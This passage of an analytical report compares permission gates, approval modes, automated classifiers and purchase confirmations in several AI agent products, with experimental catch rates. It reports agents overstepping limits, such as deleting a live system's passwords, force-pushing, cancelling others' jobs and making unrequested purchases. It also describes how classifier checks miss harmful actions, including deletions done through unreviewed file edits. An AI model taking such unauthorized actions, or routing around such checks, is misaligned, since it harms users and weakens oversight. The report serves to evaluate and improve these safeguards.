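| Credential use | Allow reading project files; ask before most commands that use a key | Classify; using a key with its own service normally passes; refuse to send secrets outside | No separate rule for reading a key in the project; ask before sending it anywhere | No separate rule for reading a key in the project; classify before sending it anywhere |

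Every entry for Codex becomes "allow" when full access is on and approvals are off. Claude Code's bypass permissions mode is similar but keeps a few prompts.

The designs differ most clearly when the agent deletes files inside the project. Suppose the programmer has two days of work that isn't in the repository yet, and the agent decides to empty the folder containing it. Codex's sandbox permits the deletion, so neither a person nor Auto-review checks it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the command goes to the classifier, which has a rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

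The sandbox protects better than the classifier when the danger comes from an unusual command. If a test script contains a hidden line that uploads the customer database, Codex's sandbox blocks the connection however the line is written. Without a sandbox, Claude Code depends on the classifier to detect the upload, and the classifier may never check the command if an allow rule covers the tests.

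Claude Code users can reduce this risk by turning on the sandbox in auto mode. A command then has no network access by default. The agent has to list the servers the command needs, and if the classifier approves, the sandbox opens a connection to those servers for that command alone. But the agent's file tools and its connections to outside services run outside the sandbox, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains.

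Companies can also refine Codex's boundary. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes the company's own settings, which allow connections to expected sites, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the machine and removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can't misuse a key provided only for setup. On a programmer's own computer, the keys may remain in place while the agent runs. A newer version of Codex blocks the use of credentials in projects the user hasn't marked as trusted, according to Vaughan.

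OpenAI's documentation doesn't treat production changes as a separate category. Most deployments need network access, so they go to a reviewer, but a change to a live system on the same machine as the agent might not. Anthropic lists many production changes, but by default its classifier identifies some sensitive systems partly by names containing "prod" or "production". A company whose live server is called "kettle-1" therefore has reason to add that name to the settings.

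Neither company's published list of blocked actions mentions spending money. A coding agent with access to a cloud account can rent a hundred servers without deleting or leaking anything, and the programmer may use that kind of command every day. The classifier might block the rental because the user never asked for it, but the documentation has no rule to that effect, and a spending limit at the cloud provider would be more reliable.

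## Confirmation rules in assistants, browsers and payment systems

An action's type is usually easier to identify in products for general users than in a coding agent's shell. An assistant connected to an email account has one tool for reading messages and another for sending them, and an online store has a button that places the order. Companies can therefore write rules specifically for purchases or messages, although a model often still has to detect when a rule applies.

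### Tool settings in Claude

Claude's apps reach other services through connectors. Each connector gives the model a set of tools for one service, such as a calendar. In April 2026, Anthropic described three settings for each tool: always allow, needs approval and block. A user could let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends invitations. On business plans, the owner of a company's account can also restrict tools for everyone. For example, a company can let Claude search email but block it from sending any, and employees can't override that.

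On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. In this mode, as in Claude Code, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. The change covers individual subscribers and the Team plan, but most new Enterprise sessions still start in Manual mode. Users who had already chosen Manual keep it. Anthropic's guide to its agent for office work, *Get started with Claude Cowork*, explains how auto mode changes the effect of each tool setting.

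| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless the automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Refused | Refused | Refused |

In auto mode, the new default, a tool set to "Needs approval" prompts the user only if the check finds something wrong. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*, in August 2026 Claude asked by default before it shared, moved or trashed a file in Google Drive. A user who accepts auto mode will no longer be asked each time, even with those tools left on "Needs approval".

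Anthropic is gradually introducing an "Always ask" setting for users who want to approve a particular tool themselves. The user's answer replaces the automated check, so there is no further check if they approve something carelessly. The setting covers only the chosen tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another one. Clicking "Always allow" later in a chat overrides the setting.

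A user who sets a calendar tool to "Always allow" to avoid prompts in Manual mode also exempts it from the automated check in auto mode, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. The exempted tool then gets less scrutiny than one left on "Needs approval".

Cowork has a separate rule for deletion and asks for explicit permission before it permanently deletes files. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this protection does not cover computer use, in which Claude moves the pointer and types in the programs on the user's screen. Claude asks before it opens each program, but once the user has approved a file manager, Claude could empty the trash there without the deletion prompt.

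Anthropic still advises people to switch to Manual mode when mistakes would be hard to undo, such as when making purchases or sending messages. Under the new default, the user has to recognize such a task before it begins.

### What browser agents ask, hand over and refuse

A browser agent buys things by clicking on a web page, not through a separate tool, and the same kind of click can open a photograph or spend $500. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have special rules for purchases, but each uses a different kind of check.

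Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to reorder 200 cardboard boxes from a supplier's website. OpenAI's current product for this is ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer and, by default, needs the owner's approval before it visits a new website. At the supplier's sign-in page, the agent pauses and the owner types the password into a secure form, which passes it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. A second model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing. The agent then fills the cart and asks for confirmation in the chat before it pays. Permission to use the website doesn't include permission to pay. The owner stays signed in until the session expires, so next month's order may not need a password.

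OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* gives a fuller list of confirmations for the app's browser. ChatGPT asks before it makes purchases, deletes data, changes account permissions, sends messages or shares personal information. The first four are also on Surapani and colleagues' list of high-risk actions. For sensitive information, ChatGPT explains what it will send, where and why, and asks immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the task.

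Whether an assistant asks before acting can depend on how it carries out the action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels for connected apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow everything. If a user has chosen "allow everything" for a connected email account, ChatGPT can send a message through it without asking, but it would ask before sending the same message from a web page. OpenAI limits this risk by leaving "allow everything" out of the standard account-wide menu, so a user has to choose it for a particular app or account. At the lower levels, ChatGPT may refuse some high-risk actions instead of asking.

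In Google's browser, Gemini first shows the owner a plan for the box order and waits for them to click "Start Task". Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says Gemini may then hand control back to the owner to make the final payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Gemini is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, submits forms, schedules events or changes the user's data. When Google launched the feature in January, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy button themselves.

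Having the user complete the last step is a stronger check than having the agent ask for approval. If ChatGPT misreads the page, it may ask the owner to approve 200 boxes when the cart contains 200 packs of ten. An owner who takes over the browser sees the quantity and total on the supplier's own checkout page. They can still place the order without reading the page, but a mistake in the agent's summary can't mislead them.

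Both gates work only if the agent stops in time. According to Google's account of its safeguards, quoted by 9to5Google, Chrome checks web addresses against a fixed list to decide when to ask about banking and medical sites. For payments and messages, the agent "will try to pause". Ordinary software can do the first check, but the second requires the agent to recognize, for example, that a button labelled "Continue" places an order. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. OpenAI likewise writes that ChatGPT "is designed to" request confirmation, and the contents page of its GPT-5.6 system card lists a test of user confirmations under model safety. OpenAI therefore treats asking for confirmation at least partly as a behaviour of the model, which can fail.

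As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from buying things, making financial trades, creating accounts or handling card details in any mode. Claude could find the boxes and compare prices, but the owner would have to place the order. Claude needs explicit permission to delete anything permanently, change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter sensitive information. Sending messages is on neither list, so in auto mode the automated check decides whether Claude may send one.

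Anthropic and OpenAI soon replaced some refusals with confirmations. In August, Anthropic still prohibited Claude in Chrome from permanently deleting anything. In July, when OpenAI was introducing its cloud browser, the browser could not sign in or pay, and a task stopped if a website required either. Neither company gives a reason for the change in its guide. They may have improved their safeguards, or users may have disliked agents that stopped just short of finishing.

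OpenAI's description of its current browser also no longer includes a requirement to watch the agent. In its 2025 system card for o3 Operator, an earlier browser agent, OpenAI required "Watch Mode" on high-risk websites such as email, along with confirmations and some refusals. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the ChatGPT agent kept a version of this mode, and users had to supervise its work on certain sites. The guide to the current cloud browser doesn't mention such a mode and says tasks can continue after users close their computer. Google and Anthropic advise people to monitor sensitive tasks but describe no general rule requiring it.

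These products have similar sign-in rules, but the rules don't protect users equally. Gemini needs permission before it uses a saved password, and Google's password manager doesn't show the password to the model. However, Gemini works in the user's own browser and can already reach any site where the user is signed in. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own sessions and starts without access to the accounts open on the user's computer. Gemini may therefore be able to reach the user's bank account without a password when ChatGPT would need one. Google partly reduces this risk by requiring extra confirmation before Gemini opens sensitive financial sites.

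### How software learns an action's type

Work, an assistant from the French company Mistral, has a simpler rule. It asks before any action in an outside system that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*. Such a rule depends only on whether a tool changes anything.

The tool's maker often supplies that fact through the marks in the Model Context Protocol. A related proposal, WebMCP, lets websites offer tools to a browser agent, so the agent can update a shopping cart directly instead of looking for the right button. In ChatGPT's desktop browser, users can open a list of a site's tools and see whether each one reads information or makes changes.

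A missing label can cause too many prompts or too few. On business plans, employees must by default approve, for each task, any connector tool that can change data, while read-only tools are exempt. But the exemption applies only if the connector labels a tool as read-only, and Anthropic reports that most custom connectors label none of their tools. Employees therefore have to approve harmless searches as well as deletions, which can lead to approval fatigue. In auto mode, the exception for destructive tools might miss an unlabelled deletion tool, which could then run with no check if the user has set it to "Always allow". Under the protocol, software should assume that an unlabelled tool is destructive, but Anthropic's guide refers only to tools that the connector labels as destructive.

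The protocol also does not check the marks against the tool's code, so their accuracy depends on the people who write them. Suppose the shop's programmer correctly marks an order lookup as read-only. A colleague later changes the lookup so that it also emails the customer that their order is under review, but forgets to update the mark. Every assistant that trusts the mark will now send those emails without asking for confirmation.

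The operator of an unfamiliar website could also mislabel a tool on purpose, for example by offering one for "checking a discount" that also starts a subscription. OpenAI doesn't accept instructions from a website or its tools as authorization for a sensitive action, and before every call ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. ChatGPT might notice that a discount check doesn't need a home address, but it can't see what the website's server does with a request that looks reasonable.

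A limit set in the connected service applies however the connector describes its tools. Claude inherits each person's permissions from the service, so an employee who can't delete a file in Google Drive can't delete it through Claude either. This protection weakens when a custom connector uses one shared credential for everybody, because Claude can then access whatever that credential can access.

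### A signed purchase

Payments are the most developed case, partly because several companies handle each payment and all of them need evidence of what the customer allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies that evidence through mandates, which are digital records with a cryptographic signature. The signature lets other companies verify who signed the mandate and detect any later change.

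In the design that Google published in September 2025, a purchase with the customer present goes roughly as follows:

1. The shop's owner asks an agent for 200 boxes for no more than $150, and the agent records the request.
2. The agent finds a supplier. The supplier prepares a cart with the exact boxes, price and delivery terms and signs it, which commits the supplier to the offer.
3. The owner reviews the cart and signs it too, creating a cart mandate.
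4. A separate payment mandate goes to the card network and the owner's bank. It tells them that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

The supplier can verify that the owner signed this cart. If the agent changed 200 boxes to 2,000 afterwards, the signature would no longer match. The card network and the bank learn that software took part in the purchase, so they can judge the risk of fraud or ask for further proof of identity. None of them can verify that the owner read the cart before signing.

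The owner can also sign an intent mandate in advance, with a price limit, an expiry date and other conditions, and the agent may complete a purchase that meets them while the owner is away. In the drone example, signing a cart is like marking a particular truck, and signing an intent mandate is like loading a profile of a type of truck.

The price limit caps the loss if the supplier enforces it, but an agent with a $150 limit can still spend $140 on 200 boxes that are too small for a kettle. To prevent this, the owner would have to think of the dimensions beforehand and specify them too.

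Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, criticized the protocol in the August 2026 article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, which Fortune republished from The Conversation. Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The retailer records an order from the user's account, the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

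This can happen because websites often give an application an access token that remains valid for weeks, and the token doesn't show that the user's instruction today was only to look. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that OpenAI's earlier agent signed every web request it sent. Such a signature could help a retailer recognize the agent, but it wouldn't show what the user had asked for either.

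Luitel writes in Fortune that AP2 meets some of the requirements for settling a dispute when an agent buys something its user didn't approve, since its records can show the user's approved limits and the information each company received. But the protocol doesn't decide who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. Fortune's headline goes further than Luitel does, calling Google's tracking "no help" in such cases.

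The headline is too strong for retailers that require a mandate. In the shirt example, the user signed neither a cart nor permission to buy, so such a retailer would refuse the order and there would be no loss to dispute. The headline is fairer for a retailer that accepts an ordinary order through a saved account, because the protocol then plays no part in the purchase. It is also partly right when the user signed a loosely worded mandate, because the record would show that they had authorized any shirt under $30, which could count against them.

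Luitel proposes checking the record before an action is allowed. Before the agent starts, its provider would convert the request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases, and the user would approve that version. Every request would include a reference number for the task. The retailer would check the signed limits at checkout, and a bank transfer could require fresh confirmation. The user would still have to notice if the provider had translated "do not buy it" wrongly, but investigators could later compare the limits with the original words.

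Google tells Chrome users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, and Anthropic holds Cowork users responsible for purchases Claude makes and messages it sends on their behalf. Even a user with a complete record of the agent's mistake may therefore have to rely on the retailer's returns policy, the bank or consumer law to get the money back.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would address part of the problem. It would generally require agents that act for a user under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. According to Luitel, the bill doesn't expressly require records that link the user's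 instruction to the retailer's order and the final charge. NIST's February 2026 draft plan covers agents inside organizations first and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it initially excludes agents that shoppers send to a store.

### Action types by product

The table shows the rules the three companies described in the second half of 2026. The entries for Claude's connected tools apply to auto mode with the "Needs approval" setting. "Check" means an automated check decides whether the action may run.

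| Action | Claude, connected tools | Claude in Chrome, auto mode | ChatGPT's browser | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Check | Refuse | Ask | User takes over the final payment |
| Message | Check | Check | Ask | Ask |
| Sign-in | User connects each service beforehand | Ask before granting an authorization | User enters the password; the session then persists | Ask before using a saved password |
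| Deletion | Ask before permanently deleting files; check for records in other services | Ask before permanent deletion | Ask | Ask, as a change to the user's data |
| Change of access | Check | Ask | Ask | No separate rule |
| Sharing personal data | Check | Ask before entering sensitive data; refuse to handle card details | Ask | Ask before submitting a form |
| New account | Check | Refuse | Ask | User takes over |

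## Experiments on whether gates catch harmful actions

Some of these products leave the decision to a person, some to a classifier and some to the agent itself. Researchers can test each by presenting actions known to be harmful and counting how many get through. In the main experiments so far, catch rates have ranged from 5% to 89%. Much of this variation depends on who or what was checking and how closely the harmful action resembled the user's request.

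### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared its classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

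The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using the testers and the classifier together would have caught only six more commands than the 937 the classifier caught alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

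The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The catch rate in Turan's model of a tired reviewer, which starts at 100% and never drops below 20%, was therefore too high throughout. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who approve prompts without reading them may get through more of them, so some of the apparent fatigue could be a difference between careful and careless testers.

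The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because the code wasn't theirs and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Even if programmers at work are more careful overall, one who was four times as vigilant as the average tester would still catch only 54% of the commands.

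The study tested one kind of gate, a prompt showing a command. A more informative prompt might have raised the testers' catch rate, as it did for the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The announcement also omits the false block rate, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have had a 100% catch rate.

The classifier had an easier task in one respect, because it seldom had to decide whether a vague request covered the dangerous command. That command replaced an ordinary one, so no user had asked for anything like it. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it run for longer, so an independent replication would be useful.

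Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from people's own projects, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode. If they kept manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both modes were equally good at catching it.

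### Danger and consent

Anthropic had published less favorable figures when it first described auto mode. It tested the classifier's quick first stage alone and then both stages together on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
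| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage eliminates nearly all false blocks but lets more harmful actions through. If one action in 200 is harmful, as in the earlier payment example, 10,000 actions would include 50 harmful ones. The first stage alone would stop about 47 of those, along with about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about 42 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Anthropic's design therefore misses about five more harmful actions to avoid about 800 interruptions, which is probably sensible for ordinary coding but less so for a live payment system.

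The 17% comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier was wrong about whether the user had consented to the action, not about whether it was dangerous. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might force-push, overwriting the earlier history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorize it. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

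The command often shows whether an action is dangerous, but whether a person consented to it depends on what they meant by something they wrote earlier, possibly before anyone knew the job would involve overwriting something. Anthropic tried to fix these errors by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

It also tested a version that received only the agent's tool calls and none of the user's messages. This version missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. It was close to a pure gate on action types, since it judged what an action would do without information about whether the user wanted it. Sorting actions by type can identify the ones that need permission, but it can't show whether the user gave it. The obvious solution is to ask the user, but then the outcome depends on how carefully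 the user reads the prompt.

### 128 ambiguous requests

Consent is hardest to judge when an agent takes the right type of action on the wrong object. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test around such cases, writing 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete stored files or branches (separate lines of work on the same code), or restart services. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects they might cover and whether they concerned a live system.

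Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code in auto mode in sealed-off containers, with imitation tools that recorded every change. In one request, a user asked the agent to cancel their old job for ticket 4812. The job list contained the right job and others with similar names, including one that belonged to somebody else. A fixed rule based on the ticket number, the owner and the system determined which objects the agent could touch.

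The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something the user hadn't authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless changes (20%). The table combines the paper's counts by task with its account of which changes the classifier reviewed.

| Task | Harmful changes | Never reached the classifier | Reached it and got through | Stopped | Harmless changes blocked |
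|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 32 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete stored files | 84 | 49 | 29 | 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete branches | 22 | 0 | 17 | 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 of 40 |
| All tasks | 142 | 51 | 64 | 27 | 22 of 111 |

The 51 changes in the third column were file edits. Auto mode lets edits inside a project run without review, because a programmer can inspect and reverse them later. In the test, the project folder also held files that listed the jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it opened the list and removed the object's entry. Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to avoid the classifier.

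These unreviewed edits explain only 11 to 36 of the 64 percentage points between the 81% miss rate here and Anthropic's 17%. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 harmful changes it did review, or 70%. If it had reviewed the edits and missed the same share of them, the overall miss rate would also have been 70%, which is 11 points lower. If it had caught all of them, it would have missed 64 of the 142 harmful changes, or 45%, which is 36 points lower.

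Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the requests. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work. Cancelling one's own job and cancelling a colleague's are the same type of action, and the two commands may differ by a single letter. The classifier isn't shown the results of the agent's searches, so it could not check who owned the job.

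The classifier did respond to signs of risk. It missed 88% of harmful changes to low-impact systems and 75% of those to high-impact ones. But its false block rate also rose between the two groups, from 9% to 35%, so much of the difference came from blocking more actions in general, harmful or not. It also seemed to catch commands with many targets more often than commands with one wrong target, although the mix of tasks explains some of that pattern.

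The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 38 with no gate. Nearly all of the improvement came from service-restart tasks, where the classifier stopped some unauthorized restarts of live systems.

The unreviewed edits show a risk in defining action types by tool. Auto mode sorted these actions by the tool the agent used, so deleting an object through a file counted as an edit. A gate on deletion has to recognize deletions by their effect, whatever tool the agent uses, so it is more reliable in the storage service than in the agent software. Better sorting would not have caught the other 64 misses, because the classifier reviewed those actions and allowed them. Preventing them requires checking ownership or giving the agent a credential that has no access to other people's jobs.

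In April 2026, Ji and colleagues tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, once on each request. Another model judged whether each change was harmful, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. In a real company, removing an entry from a list deletes something only if other software acts on the list. Anthropic has also given the classifier more information since April. The 81% therefore measures an older gate on deliberately difficult requests, and it doesn't conflict with the 89% catch rate for blatantly dangerous commands.

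Tests with deliberate attacks measure how well a gate resists an attacker, and they can't replace tests of ordinary mistakes. This also applies to the attack tests that Anthropic commissioned, which Willison (2026) would like outsiders to confirm.

### Purchases, messages and private data

Few experiments have looked at gates on anything other than code and server commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the participant's task required. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

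One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. Participants in the third group set gates by action type before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

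The table shows how often participants approved each unrequested action when a prompt appeared.

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Model filtered the prompts | Participant's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
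| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |

Participants who answered every prompt stopped 60% of the unrequested actions, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. These participants read sentences instead of commands and answered only 18 prompts. More than a third of those prompts concerned something they hadn't asked for, so they had reason to stay alert. The harm was also milder than erasing a disk, and someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it.

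The model in the second group identified every unrequested action, but 46% of them still went ahead because participants approved them.

The third group's results weaken the case for gates on action types. These participants received about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but they stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked both unrequested reads without blocking any necessary action, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

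If prompts tire users, fewer prompts should lead to better decisions, but they didn't here. The experiment was probably too short to test this, since 18 prompts in about ten minutes don't tire people much. It also compared whole designs, so we can't tell why the third group approved more. Some participants in that group were recruited later, without random assignment, but the pattern was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the third group and the group that saw every prompt remained reliable. Still, the study is evidence that letting users write rules by type of action does not by itself protect them.

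Yan also measured how well a model sorted 120 tools into types from their names and descriptions. When the software applied a simulated "never" rule to each type, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden type and stopped 4% of those that didn't. The sample included deliberately ambiguous tools, so errors may be rarer in everyday use. Any such errors add to those people make when they answer.

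### Whether the agent stops to ask

In a browser, there may be no separate software that recognizes a purchase, so the agent has to stop on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well several models followed a confirmation policy while operating a computer, with 1.00 as a perfect score. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Luna is the smallest.

| Model | Purchases and other payments | High-stakes messages | General confirmations |
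|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Every model did better on purchases and important messages than on the general category. This fits the idea that it is easier to gate a narrow, familiar type of action than to enforce a broad instruction to ask when something matters. The card reports no separate scores for deletions or changes of access. It also doesn't give the number of test cases or distinguish missed confirmations from needless ones, so a score of 0.98 doesn't necessarily mean that two purchases in a hundred went through without confirmation.

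Even on that reading, the agent would be a more reliable part of the gate than the person. If it asks before 98% of harmful purchases and the person stops 17% of those it asks about, together they stop 16.7%. If the agent always asked, that figure would rise by only a third of a percentage point.

OpenAI tests destructive actions separately, by giving a model a coding task in a folder where someone else's changes are in the way. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving those changes intact, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, while Terra scored 0.81 and Luna 0.73. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored only 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. A model can avoid destroying anything by doing very little, so the combined score is more informative for someone who wants the work done. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting changes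 even without those instructions.

### How often agents overstep

A gate is less useful if the agent rarely does anything harmful. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do harm, using 500 harmless coding tasks that each contained something the agent should leave alone. In one task, a user asks the agent to clean up a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

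Across about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI took out-of-scope actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. The fourth product, OpenHands, asks before it continues, and it took such actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. The same Claude model overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. These results are some of the best experimental support for limiting the whole agent, because the product that generally stops to ask took far fewer unwanted actions of every type. But the products also differ in other ways, and an agent that stops early has less opportunity to do harm.

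The wording of the request also mattered. In a set of paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the request specified what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks when Qu and colleagues removed that passage and changed nothing else. Users can therefore prevent some harm by stating limits at the start, though such instructions don't enforce those limits.

Newer models seem to overstep less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or take excessive access in realistic browsing and office work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

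The developer site Tenten gives figures from OpenAI's computer-use evaluation with and without Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewing agent.

| Model | Unintended behaviour without Auto-review | With Auto-review | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | About four-fifths |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | One quarter |

The gate removed most of Sol's unintended behaviour but little of Astra's. One likely reason is that Astra no longer made the obvious mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes were hard for the reviewer to catch too. A catch rate measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor, even if the gate is as good as before. Astra without the gate also did better than Sol with it, so a company that can make only one improvement might gain more from a better model than from a gate.

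### The payment example with measured rates

In the earlier example, one payment in 200 was harmful and each harmful payment lost $1,000. A gate that caught every harmful payment would save an average of $5 per payment, and a human check cost 50 cents. The reviewer's 60% catch rate was an assumption, which the experiments can now replace.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Saved per payment | Left after a 50-cent check |
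|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | $0.85 | $0.35 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | $0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Anthropic's classifier, same study | 89% | $4.45 | $3.95 |
| Auto mode on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 19% | $0.95 | $0.45 |
| Yan's participants who saw every prompt, two unrequested purchases | 66% | $3.31 | $2.81 |

A person's check pays for itself only if the catch rate is above 10%. Anthropic's testers had a higher rate than that at the start of a session but a lower one after 50 prompts. The shop in the example makes 20 payments and 380 file edits a day. If the manager reviews only the payments and starts each day fresh, the gate prevents $17 of losses for $10 of checking. If the manager also reviews the edits, most of the payments come up after the 50th prompt, so the payment checks prevent little more than $5 of losses for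 the same $10. Checking the edits costs another $190. The measured rates therefore favor asking a person about payments alone over asking about everything, but by a much smaller margin than the assumed 60% catch rate did.

False blocks could eliminate that margin. If the manager wrongly refused one harmless payment in ten and each refusal cost $5, the gate would need a catch rate above 20% to save money. The classifier's savings also depend on its false block rate. At Anthropic's 0.4% rate, wrong refusals would cost about two cents per payment. At the 20% rate from the ambiguous requests, they would cost about a dollar, slightly more than the 95 cents the gate saved. The cost may be lower in practice, because a blocked agent often finds another way to do the job.

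Every row of the table except the last covers commands and file changes on computers, so those rows are a poor guide to payments. A manager may understand a request to refund $60 to a named customer much better than a programmer understands a line of shell code, and Yan's participants did stop two-thirds of the unrequested purchases. But a refund for the wrong order can look exactly like a correct one, with a plausible name and amount, whereas a command that erases a disk looks wrong to anyone who reads it.

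The shop could measure its own rate using Anthropic's design. Every few weeks, it could mix a fake request to refund the wrong order in with the real requests, make sure no money would move, and record whether the manager approved it.

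## What usage records show about approvals

Most of the published figures on how people answer permission prompts in ordinary use come from one company, Anthropic, and cover programmers using Claude Code, so the figures are a weak guide to how a shop manager would handle refunds.

### Prompts and plans

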